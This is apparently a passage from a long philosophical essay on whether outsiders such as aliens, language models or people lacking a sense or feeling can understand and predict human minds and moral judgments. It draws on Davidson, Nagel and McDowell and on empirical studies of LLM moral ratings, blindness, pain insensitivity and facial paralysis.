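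Jack worked out what followed from Pam's beliefs and predicted that she would expect Sam to lose his Clear. The same method would mislead him about the Azande's views on witches. He could correct his mistake by listening to what the Azande say about a dead man's relatives after an autopsy, without consulting an oracle himself. The case is evidence against predicting people by logic alone, but much weaker evidence that a predictor must share the way of life of the people he predicts.

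Taking part may still be the easiest way to learn. Evans-Pritchard used the oracle to run his own household while he lived with the Azande, and reported that it worked as well as any other method he knew. Winch also thought that every human society has to make sense of birth, death and sexual relations, which he called "limiting notions." If he was right, an anthropologist can start from these shared concerns when trying to understand any human society, but an alien that reproduced by splitting in two might not be able to.

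Winch's claims remain controversial. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, Pettit (2000) finds Winch's account of how we understand individuals persuasive, but thinks Winch established none of his claims about whole societies.

### Could a mind be too different to recognize?

Winch assumed that people could think very differently from us and that we could still come to understand them. Davidson, who posed the problem of radical interpretation, doubted that we can even make sense of a completely alien way of thinking. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), Davidson attacks the idea that different groups might organize the world through entirely different systems of concepts. His argument goes roughly like this:

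1. If a creature's concepts were completely different from ours, we couldn't translate its language.
2. To recognize that it has a language, we have to be able to attribute detailed beliefs and intentions to it.
3. We can't attribute such beliefs and intentions without translating its words.
4. We can't translate its words without assuming that it agrees with us about most things.
5. So we could never be in a position to judge that a creature has concepts or beliefs radically different from ours.

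The second step relies on talking being more than making noises. Someone who asserts that the café is closed must intend to present himself as believing that it is. The fourth step is the principle of charity. Davidson holds that disagreements make sense only against a background of agreement. If a friend sees a ketch and calls it a "yawl," he may have mistaken one kind of two-masted boat for another, or he may use the word differently. We can ask which only because we agree with him about so much else, including that there is a boat.

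Someone might reply that an alien language could be, in Davidson's phrase, "largely true but not translatable." Davidson doesn't think we understand truth well enough apart from translation to make sense of this. He appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to produce a statement like this one for every sentence:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

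The words after "if and only if" must translate the German sentence. Davidson thinks this requirement captures our best intuition about what truth is, so he sees little hope of explaining what it would mean for a sentence to be true but untranslatable.

Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which we could translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. A Saturnian could then assure us that the Plutonians were talking. Davidson answers that we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

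The third step seems the weakest. Archaeologists recognize Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, as writing because people made it and it resembles scripts they can read, although nobody can read Linear A itself. Davidson could reply that they also expect it to be translatable given enough evidence. The example still shows that we can recognize a language before we can translate it, though it leaves open how much we could recognize without any prospect of translation.

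If Davidson is right, though, his argument supports the case for outside models of people. An alien that recognized us as speakers would have to agree with us about a great deal, and could use that agreement to work out the rest. But Davidson doesn't guarantee that it would recognize us as speakers. Agreement about boats and weather also wouldn't be enough for the alien to understand us, since Wittgenstein's traveler shares that much with the people he visits and knows their language, yet still doesn't understand them.

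The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought Davidson's view left too little room for things we can't understand. As Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel asks us to consider people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old. They will never grasp some truths that we can, so there may also be beings who grasp truths that we never could.

Edward replies that Nagel never deals with Davidson's reason for tying truth to translation. He also argues that Davidson can accept that some truths are beyond us. Suppose a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign. The players explain, using only words the child knows, that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow the explanation. In the same way, a superior being's statements might all be translatable into English even though no human could understand the translations.

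This defends Davidson against Nagel's charge, but it also makes translation a less reliable way to understand other minds. An alien might translate everything we say into its own language and still fail to understand some of it.

Nagel makes a simpler point in a 1979 lecture, *The Limits of Objectivity*. The universe probably contains a great deal of life, and some creatures may be so unlike us that we couldn't recognize what they do as behavior. He thinks it still makes sense to suppose that they have minds, just as physicists can describe a new particle before they know how to detect it. That seems right, and by the same reasoning an alien could fail to recognize that we have minds. Davidson's argument is about which minds we could recognize, and it would be surprising if the universe contained only those.

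### What biologists don't know about bats

Nagel's best-known example is the bat, which finds its way mainly by sonar, giving out rapid shrieks and listening for the echoes (*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, 1974, reissued 2024). People can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouths and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but at best this tells them what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, and he thinks our minds lack the resources to imagine it.

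Biologists have learned to predict a good deal about bats without finding out how echolocation feels to them. Around 1940, Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos found that bats with their ears or mouths covered flew into wires they would normally dodge. Biologists can also predict that a bat closing in on a moth will call faster and faster until its calls run together into a buzz.

An outsider might also lack a creature's concepts. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist who has no sense of sight. The Martian could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon but would never understand the human concept of a rainbow. With some knowledge of optics, it could still predict that a child asked to show someone the rainbow will point somewhere on an arc about 42 degrees from the spot directly opposite the sun.

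Having the experience and the concept doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Frank knows what thirst is like and has the concept of beer, but he can't tell whether a stranger outside the café will go in. Knowing what an experience is like, having the creature's concepts and being able to predict what it will do can therefore occur separately, so evidence that an outsider lacks one doesn't show that it lacks the others.

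Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology" that he thinks could narrow the gap in outsiders' knowledge of experience. It would describe the structure of experiences to beings that can't have them, such as sight to a person blind from birth, but he expects it to leave something out. In his 1979 lecture, he says that even a very complete account of a cockroach's sense of taste wouldn't tell us exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it, and that the gulf may be even deeper for "values, goals, and forms of life."

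He may be right if he means that we couldn't fully appreciate a cockroach's goals. But behavior usually reveals more about an animal's goals than about what its experiences feel like. Someone who watched what a cockroach ate and avoided could learn whether it preferred eggs to other foods without knowing how eggs taste to it.

### An alien among people

Nagel also considers the reverse case, in which intelligent bats or Martians study us. They might be unable to imagine our experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing in particular it is like to be human. He allows that they might learn more about our brains than we ever will.

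A lion that lives near a village might learn when the herders bring their cattle home without understanding what it is to own a cow. But lions aren't very good at learning about people, so we can't learn much about outsiders in general from their failures. A better test case is an intelligent alien that has recordings of everything people have ever said and done but has never taken part in any of it.

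The alien could probably learn a lot about promising. If Frank tells his brother "I'll be there at six," he may be making a promise, a guess or a threat, or rehearsing a line from a play. The recordings would show what usually happens after each. People who have promised usually turn up even when they would rather be elsewhere, and apologize if they don't. Their friends accept a broken-down tram as an excuse but not a better invitation, and can release them from the promise. People also correct children who get this wrong, and the alien could learn from those corrections. Like the neighbor with her pebble, it could keep track of Frank's obligations without feeling bound by anything.

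Reactions to jokes look harder to predict. A joke that makes Frank laugh on Monday may bore him on Tuesday because he has heard it, and a new joke can work because it isn't like the old ones. Frank's friend can try a joke on herself first, but unless the alien happens to have a similar sense of humor, it would have to learn from the recordings what amuses different people and why. That may be very difficult, but human comedians also test their material on audiences, since their own reactions aren't a reliable guide. If the alien did learn to predict laughter, it could make Frank laugh by choosing jokes it expected to work, though it still might not see what was funny.

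Mourning presents a different difficulty. Suppose Frank's brother dies, and Frank goes back to work the day after the funeral, seems fine for months, and then breaks down at a tram stop. His friends probably wouldn't have predicted the day, but they would understand at once. The alien could learn from other people's lives that reminders of the dead can bring on grief long afterward, and it might predict Frank's breakdown as well as his friends could. But if its species didn't die or form attachments, it couldn't imagine breaking down like that itself, and more recordings might not help. An alien that had lost a companion might understand Frank's grief quite well, even if it had eight legs and no sense of sight.

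## Whether an outsider can apply human moral concepts to new cases

The alien's recordings would also include many people calling one another cruel, brave, rude or generous. The alien could look up which acts people had called cruel, but a new act would be harder to judge. Suppose Frank stops inviting his brother to the café and doesn't tell him why. Frank's friends could say whether this was cruel once they knew a little more about the brothers, but it's less obvious that the alien could.

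The word "cruel" both describes an act and condemns it. Philosophers call concepts like this thick, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives courage, generosity, murder and betrayal as other examples. Someone who calls Jane courageous praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, involve much less description.

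R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, thought that the description and the evaluation in a word like "tactful" could be separated. On his view, to call a remark tactful is to say that it has certain ordinary features and to commend it for having them. Someone who didn't care about tact could learn which features those were, ignore the praise, and apply the word to the same remarks as everyone else.

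### McDowell's outsider

The philosopher John McDowell attacked this view in a 1981 article. The argument that philosophers usually draw from it goes roughly like this:

1. The acts a community calls cruel may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using the idea of cruelty.
2. Someone who doesn't share the community's concern with cruelty can go only by features described without that idea.
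3. To get from old cases to new ones, this outsider needs a pattern in those features.
4. So the outsider might memorize every past case and still be unable to tell which new acts the community will call cruel.

The first step is called the shapelessness thesis because it holds that cruel acts, described neutrally, have no common shape. Roberts, in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, points out that shapelessness was McDowell's main concern and that the argument about the outsider comes more from later writers.

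McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they differ in some other way too. If Frank's silence is cruel and another man's isn't, something else about the two cases must differ, such as the other man's brother having asked to be left alone. Someone with unlimited time could therefore list every possible cruel act in neutral terms, but the list might not have any pattern.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples that make the shapelessness thesis attractive. Margaret Little observes that it can be cruel to kick a dog, to make fun of someone who is easily hurt, or to forget to invite someone to a party, but that the pain a doctor causes during a spinal tap is different. Simon Kirchin imagines an adult who won't share chocolate with a child who desperately wants some. This might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If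 someone has just hurt the child's feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate.

These examples rule out simple rules, such as "an act is cruel if it causes pain," but not complicated ones. The verdict on the chocolate always changes because of something an outsider could describe, such as tooth decay or a child's hurt feelings. Kirchin thinks such changes could go on indefinitely, but the same is true of many things that people and machines learn to recognize. Väyrynen notes that philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" without relying on the idea of a horse. Image classifiers can still learn to identify horses in new photographs.

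Väyrynen also separates two versions of the shapelessness thesis. On the weak version, no neutral description is part of what "cruel" means. On the strong version, no neutral description unites the cruel acts, whether or not it is part of the meaning. Only the strong version would prevent an outsider from applying the concept to new cases. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing that water is H₂O, and cruel acts might likewise share a neutral pattern that isn't part of the concept. McDowell argued that nothing guarantees such a pattern, which is far from showing that none exists. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature.

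### Does an outsider have to care?

A skilled bully knows which remark will hurt most. He may not share his victims' disapproval of cruelty, and may even enjoy cruelty, yet he can judge new cases of it as well as anyone. So judging new cases can't require sharing the community's concern in the sense of being against cruelty.

Williams supported McDowell's argument but required less. He thought an anthropologist studying a society with strict ideas about chastity must "grasp imaginatively" what the society sees in those ideas, but doesn't have to accept them, even privately. This requirement is more plausible, and the bully meets it. It is also close to simulation, since the anthropologist pretends to hold a value and sees which acts then strike her as unchaste.

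Hare replied that an outsider could apply a moral concept without pretending to share its value, by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. Defenders of shapelessness answer that the resemblance is evaluative, so only someone who grasps the value can see it.

Roberts distinguishes two ways to understand the outsider's difficulty. It might be impossible to copy the community's use of a word by attending only to neutral features. Or a neutral pattern might exist but be so hard to detect that anyone looking for it will almost certainly end up relying on the community's evaluations. The second difficulty is a much greater obstacle to an anthropologist with a year's worth of notes than to an alien with recordings of everyone who has ever lived.

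### The argument from finite learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern. They point out that descriptive information plays a major role in moral judgment. For example, someone might judge an act wrong after learning that it broke a promise, then right after learning that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result.

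Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument is about how people learn to use moral words. A child hears "cruel" applied to a limited number of examples and then applies it to new ones, mostly as other people do. They think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and the child has learned to recognize it, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can put it into words.

Wittgenstein denied that there is any one feature all games share. One game may share a feature with a second, and the second may share a different feature with a third, like members of a family who have the same nose or the same chin. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games still share a more complicated property, that of having at least one feature on a finite list. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, points out that this would be trivial if the list named every game.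 To help a learner, the list has to be much shorter and cover games nobody has invented yet.

Tsu thinks Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't shown that a pattern must exist, and offers several other explanations of how people learn concepts. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn what typical examples are like. People take longer to recognize that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, although both are equally birds. John Horty's work suggests that people learn rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. Tsu also borrows Jay Garfield's objection that any pattern people learn would have to be short and clear because human minds are limited, so somebody should have stated it by now.

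These are good objections to the claim that every cruel act shares one property. They are weaker support for the view that outsiders can't learn the concept, because a neural network can learn typical examples and exceptions too. Garfield's objection also seems to put too strict a limit on what people can learn. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it.

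### A pattern in us

McDowell's defenders have a better answer, which is that cruel acts may have nothing in common except how people react to them. On this view, children learn to say "cruel" in the same cases because they already have, or are acquiring, similar reactions. People group these acts together because they share a form of life, much as they share a sense of what is funny.

Tsu illustrates this with filial piety, the Chinese virtue of devotion to one's parents. A grown man puts on colorful clothes and dances in front of his elderly parents. A Chinese observer sees an act of filial piety, while a foreigner may have no idea why it counts as one, even after watching several such dances and noticing what they have in common.

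The foreigner would at least get the next dance right, but an act that looks completely different would be a harder test. The classic collection of Chinese stories that includes the dancing son also praises a boy who let mosquitoes bite him so that they would leave his parents alone. Someone who had learned only about dances wouldn't predict that the boy would be praised, but someone who had noticed that both sons put their parents' comfort ahead of their own dignity or comfort might, even without admiring either of them.

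If the pattern does lie in people's reactions, an outsider could still study it. Human brains are finite, and something about an act as people see or hear of it leads them to react as they do. A predictor that learned how those reactions work could anticipate the verdict on a new act without reacting the same way. The defender can say that the reactions can only be properly described as seeing something *as cruel*. That may be true of descriptions in words, but a predictor doesn't need words, just as Frank's neighbor kept track of his debts with a pebble and had no word for them.

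Predicting what people will call cruel is also different from knowing what is cruel. A whole community can be wrong, as many people now think earlier generations were about public executions. An outsider might predict a community's verdicts very well and have no way to tell which ones were mistaken. McDowell was writing about what the concept applies to, so even perfect predictions of how people use the word wouldn't refute him.

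### What would count as evidence?

One way to test for a neutral pattern would be to give learners neutral descriptions of many acts, each labeled cruel or not cruel, but leave out a whole category, such as excluding people from a group. The experimenter would then ask the learners about Frank and his brother. If learners got better at the missing category as they studied more examples from the other categories, this would be good evidence of a pattern in the neutral features. If they improved only on close variations of what they had seen, while people who understood the point of the word "cruel" handled the missing category easily, McDowell's view would look stronger.

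Neither success nor failure would be decisive. A learner that failed might have had too few examples or a poor way of learning from them. If a learner succeeded, a defender of McDowell could say that it had acquired the right sensibility. That reply would be empty unless the defender had said beforehand what the sensibility involves besides getting the answers right, such as being bothered by cruelty.

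The limits of people's own moral judgment also limit what we should expect of an outsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that reliable moral judgment is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and interact in regular ways. One reply is that moral skill can work across a wide range of cases and still fail in completely new circumstances. If so, an outsider that failed in the same circumstances would be no worse than the people it was predicting.

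### Machines that predict moral judgments

Researchers have run a rougher version of this test on language models. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained an early example, Delphi, on moral judgments from many people. It handled complex situations better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but it also picked up biases from the people who supplied the judgments. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rate 464 scenarios from published psychology studies. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell exactly together.

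The model may have done well because its training text contained those scenarios or others very like them. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by changing a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to alter their meaning a lot. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions after seeing some rated examples. The researchers warned both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake.

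| Scenario (original / reworded) | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Trying to locate the owner / key of an expensive briefcase one has found | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |

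People's average rating changed from good to bad, or from bad to good, in eight of the 30 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini's never did. The other models reacted more to the changes, but still less than people:

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
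| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama that its developers trained further on data from psychology experiments, and the extra training made little difference here.

The near-perfect correlations for the original wording are less impressive than they look. People rated 16 of those acts as good and 14 as bad, all about two points or more from zero, so a rater who gave every good act one score and every bad act another would also have had a correlation of 0.99 with people. The reworded acts were harder partly because people rated most of them near the middle, where sorting acts into good and bad isn't enough to match people's ratings closely.

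Some of the human answers were odd too. On average, people disapproved of leaving children alone in a car for two seconds on a hot day (−1.87) and of shaking a crying baby doll until its battery died (−1.62). They approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection (1.76). Some may have been skimming, or may have let the act they expected to read about influence their view of the one described. The models seem to have done the same to a much greater degree.

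Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to text that looks similar, and shouldn't be expected to generalize to text with a similar meaning. This fits their results for GPT-4o-mini well, but it seems too strong as a claim about language models in general. A model learns by predicting how text continues, and a story about shaming an elder continues differently from one about shaving him, so training rewards a model for telling them apart. Llama changed its ratings nearly three times as much as GPT-4o-mini did, which suggests that the weakness varies a good deal between models. All four models are also old. The newest general-purpose ones, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1, came out in 2024, so the experiment is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would do with the same scenarios.

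The mistakes also differ somewhat from those McDowell's argument predicts. His outsider knows exactly what happened but can't tell whether it was cruel, whereas a model that condemns a man for giving an elder a shave seems to have misidentified what happened. Even an anthropologist with no sympathy for local ideas about respect for the elderly would notice the difference between a shave and a humiliation.

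### Learning from people who care

Even if a current model rated every reworded scenario as people do, along with a thousand unpublished ones, this would not show that Jackson, Pettit and Smith were right and that the model had found the pattern, because the model would not have learned from neutral descriptions. Its training text comes from people who are bothered by cruelty and often write about it. They accuse one another of it, make excuses, explain in advice columns why a joke went too far, and write novels in which readers can tell that a character is cruel long before anyone says so. Even the words for events often carry an evaluation, as "murder" and "betray" do. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

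A defender of shapelessness could therefore accept the model's success. The people who wrote the text had already used their own sensibility to group the cruel acts together, and the model learned the grouping from them. Its success would leave open whether the acts have anything in common apart from people's reactions to them.

If a model rated new cases accurately, that would count against the idea that only someone who shares the concern behind a moral concept can apply it to new cases, unless the model had come to share that concern. Whether it had would depend on what sharing a concern requires. If it requires feeling bad about cruelty, the model's ratings are no evidence either way. If it requires only an internal state that responds to the things people care about and affects the verdict in the right way, an accurate model might well have one, and an alien might too.

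The alien's recordings would help it in much the same way that the training text helps the model. It could hear Frank's brother complain that he had learned about the evenings at the café from a neighbor, and hear Frank's friends argue about whether Frank owed his brother an explanation. It would be much closer to McDowell's outsider if it had only silent film of what people did and a list of the acts they had called cruel.

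## People who recognize states they have never had

Some people are born unable to see, feel pain, move their faces or use their arms. If recognizing a state in someone else requires the machinery for having that state, these people should be unable to recognize the states they lack, or at least be worse at it than other people.

People who recognize a state they have never had differ from other people only in lacking that state. A woman who has never felt a burn still has a human brain, human friends and a language full of talk about pain. Her success at recognizing pain in others could show that a predictor can do without one piece of human machinery, but not that it can do without all of it at once.

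### Blindness

Blind children know from an early age that other people can see things at a distance and can't see them in the dark. Adults who have been blind from birth know how peering differs from gazing or gawking. A skeptic could say that these adults have only learned how sighted people use the words.

Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, tested whether blind people think about sight as sighted people do. Nine adults born blind and 13 sighted adults listened to short stories while in a brain scanner. In some stories, a character learned something by sight, for instance by recognizing a friend's handwriting. In others, the character learned it by ear, for instance by recognizing footsteps. After each story, the listeners rated how the character felt, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). The groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. For bad events that the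 character saw, the blind group averaged 1.95 and the sighted group 1.88. For good ones, the averages were 3.43 and 3.65.

That was an easy test, since anyone who knows that losing a game is unpleasant can rate the loser's feelings without knowing anything about vision. The brain scans are more informative. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, had already found that people born blind use the same brain regions as sighted people to think about what others think. Koster-Hale and her colleagues examined one of these regions, the right temporo-parietal junction, which lies above and behind the right ear. In both blind and sighted people, its activity patterns during different stories about seeing resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns during stories about hearing. For sighted people, the average similarity was 1.1 between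 stories of the same kind and 0.95 between stories of different kinds. For blind people, the figures were 1.1 and 0.93.

These differences are small and come from small groups, and the matching region on the left told the two kinds of story apart only in sighted people. The region on the right could also register that someone learned a thing by sight without representing anything about what sight is like. That would still be enough to predict what the person now knows.

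Blind children take longer to learn about minds. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave children spoken versions of tasks like the one with Sally's marble. In one, a thermos turned out to contain sunflower seeds. In harder tasks, the children had to say what one person thinks another believes.

| Children aged 7 to 10 | Number tested | Average on the simpler tasks (out of 4) | Average on the harder tasks (out of 4) |
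|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 60 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Legally blind, with some sight | 33 | 3.85 | 3.09 |
| Totally blind | 23 | 3.17 | 2.30 |

The sighted children scored full marks by age eight, and both blind groups did so by eleven. Among children with large vocabularies, the totally blind did not score significantly lower than the sighted, even at the younger ages.

This delay probably arises because blind children have less evidence to learn from. They can't watch someone look for a toy in the wrong place, as a sighted toddler can, and have to hear about it instead. Lacking the state in question can't explain the delay, because the tasks are about false beliefs, and blind children have plenty of those. Yang and colleagues also suggest that blindness changes how children experience their own bodies, which makes it harder to take someone else's perspective. That may contribute, but the importance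 of vocabulary fits better with the idea that conversation can replace what the children don't see.

### Pain

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer studied 12 people born unable to feel pain. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes the tests. The patients showed no discomfort when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied heat of 50 degrees Celsius. They then rated, from 1 to 10, how much various things would hurt other people, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings matched those of a large comparison group. They were also about as likely as other people to see pain in a face.

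The patients did worse with video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar. The clips showed no pained faces and included no cries, so viewers had to judge from the accident alone. The patients gave lower ratings than the comparison group and disagreed more with one another.

The first two tasks draw on things a person can learn from others, such as which injuries people complain about and how they look when they are hurt. Unlike most viewers, the patients can't wince at the clips, so their results are some evidence that feeling pain helps people judge it. But a patient who judged by her own body would have expected the gymnast to feel little, so the patients must have had some other way of judging, which worked less well. If they had seen many such falls with the faces visible, they might have learned to correct their ratings.

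The patients also showed signs of using a different method. Those who scored higher on an emotional empathy questionnaire saw more pain in others, but the comparison group showed no such link. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) summarizes a later brain-imaging study by Danziger and other colleagues, which compared 13 patients with 13 other people. In both groups, videos of injuries and pained faces activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two areas associated with pain. More activity there went with more bodily arousal in the comparison group but not in the patients. The patients' empathy scores were instead related to activity in areas that people use to take someone else's perspective.

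Danziger's team suggests that these two "pain" areas respond to how distressing something is, and they are also active in grief and rejection. The patients had presumably felt both, so they had suffered even though they had never felt physical pain. Their success is therefore little evidence of how a creature that had never suffered would do.

### Actions and expressions people can't make

In the 1990s, researchers found cells in monkeys' brains that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. The discovery of these cells, called mirror neurons, led to a popular theory that people recognize an action by silently imitating it with their own motor system. People born without arms have never been able to imitate a hand playing the guitar.

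In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that five people born with missing or severely shortened arms could judge an actor's state of mind, or how an action would turn out, as well as people with typical arms. For *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they tested three more and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical arms. An actress mimed 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors. Viewers saw each action first for a third of a second and then in longer and longer clips until they could name it. The eight recognized the actions at least as quickly as the comparison group, needing a median of 4.3 clips compared with 4.7.

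In a harder task, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots marking his head and main joints. Seven of the eight people had legs, so their performance on arm actions could be compared with their performance on other actions.

| Viewers | Arm actions recognized from dots (median out of 20) | Other actions recognized from dots (median out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
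| 27 people with typical arms | 14 | 17 |

The eighth, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. When an actor mimed the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognized nearly all of them, so the difficulty came from the dots.

In 2016, Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone was enough even for images as poor as the dots, because two of the first five participants did well with them. They changed their minds after testing a larger group. They now think that people recognize familiar actions by sight and that imitation serves as a backup when the image is poor, perhaps by keeping an odd movement in memory while the viewer works out what it is. They compare this to lip-reading, which helps people follow speech in a noisy room but isn't needed in a quiet one.

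Some of the eight had experience of hand movement. Only three had no trace of either arm, and one had fully working hands attached just below her shoulders. But a few fingers are unlikely to explain why the group did so well with the mimed actions, since having them didn't help much with the dots.

Research on facial expressions has produced the same result, though it is more contested. Moebius syndrome is a rare condition that paralyzes the face from birth. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) gave 11 people with the syndrome five difficult tests and compared them with 25 highly educated young adults. The tests included naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, reading a state of mind from the eyes alone and telling real smiles from fake ones. Two of the 11, including one of the most severely paralyzed,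 did about as well as the comparison group on all five. These two also tended to confuse the same expressions as other people, which suggests that they weren't using an unusual strategy.

The other nine fell short on at least one test, which sounds like strong evidence that facial movement matters. But the standard was strict. A score counted as normal only if it was no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average, and about 80 percent of people in such a group would manage that on any one test. If the five tests were unrelated, only about a third would manage it on all of them:

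0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

By that reckoning, about seven out of 11 people without facial paralysis would also have fallen short on at least one test. The true number would be lower, since people who do well on one of these tests probably do well on the others. Moebius syndrome also often affects eyesight and perception. Seven of the nine did just as badly, or worse, at recognizing who a face belonged to or what emotion a voice expressed, and facial paralysis doesn't obviously explain either problem.

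So people can read expressions very well without being able to make them. This doesn't show that they could do it without being able to feel the emotions, because a person whose face doesn't move can still be frightened or disgusted.

### Losing a feeling and its recognition together

The best evidence that feeling an emotion helps people recognize it in others comes from patients with brain damage. In 2005 Alvin Goldman, one of the founders of simulation theory, and Chandra Sripada reviewed cases in which such damage had impaired both abilities for a particular emotion. A patient known as NK, whose insula was damaged, reported feeling less disgust than other people. He also had trouble recognizing disgust in faces and voices, but was much better at recognizing other emotions. Another patient, SM, had lost the use of her amygdala and had similar problems with fear.

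Goldman and Sripada argued that simulation predicts such paired deficits. If people recognize disgust in a face by feeling a trace of it themselves, someone who can't feel disgust will have trouble recognizing it. If people instead consult stored facts about faces, there's no particular reason for both abilities to be lost together. A theory-theorist can say that the same brain region happens to support both, but that explanation comes after the fact.

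A larger group of patients has Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that gradually destroys brain cells. Many of them have particular difficulty recognizing disgust in faces. Vannuscorps and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the disease damages many parts of the brain and also impairs vision and reasoning. They also cite a study of 108 people with brain injuries in which Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found no link between recognizing expressions and damage to the motor system. That result counts against the idea that people read faces by imitating them, but not against Goldman and Sripada's view, since the same study linked recognition to areas that register sensations from the body.

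These patients keep some understanding of other people's feelings. NK still knew what sorts of things disgust people. In 2009 Hillel Aviezer and colleagues showed people with the Huntington's mutation faces placed on bodies and in scenes. The participants had trouble with expressions shown in isolation, but they used the surroundings to interpret a face about as much as other people did. Someone who loses a feeling seems to lose a quick way of reading faces but keep slower ones.

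The timing of the loss may also explain why these patients do worse than people who never had the ability. A driver who has relied on satellite navigation for 30 years may get lost when it fails, even on roads that a neighbor without it knows well. The paired losses are good evidence that people ordinarily use their own feelings to recognize disgust and fear, but weaker evidence that someone who had never felt disgust, and had learned to recognize it another way, would do badly.

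### Do similar people read each other better?

Psychologists long described autistic people as poor mindreaders. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people misread autistic people too, but that everyone blames autistic people for the misunderstanding because they are the minority. Milton called this mutual misreading the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes his description of it as a breakdown "that can happen between any two people" but is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

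Some findings fit Milton's proposal well. According to *Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, non-autistic people recognize fewer of autistic people's facial expressions, struggle to identify their mental states and overestimate how helpful they are when talking to them. But the proposal doesn't by itself imply that autistic people read one another well. *Do you feel me?* describes an experiment in which autistic observers were just as bad as non-autistic ones at recognizing autistic people's expressions from photographs.

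In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested more directly whether similarity helps people communicate, using a version of the game of telephone. They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. The first person in each chain heard a story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Three chains had only autistic people, three had only non-autistic people, and three alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved the story about as well as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost more of it. People in mixed chains also felt less rapport with their partners.

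The result became well known, but a larger study did not replicate it. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports this follow-up, which had 311 participants and a plan that a journal had accepted in advance. Mixed chains passed on information as well as the others did. People in non-autistic chains reported the most rapport, and rapport improved when people knew their partners' diagnoses. The paper suggests that more varied participants and some changes in method may explain why its results differed from the original ones.

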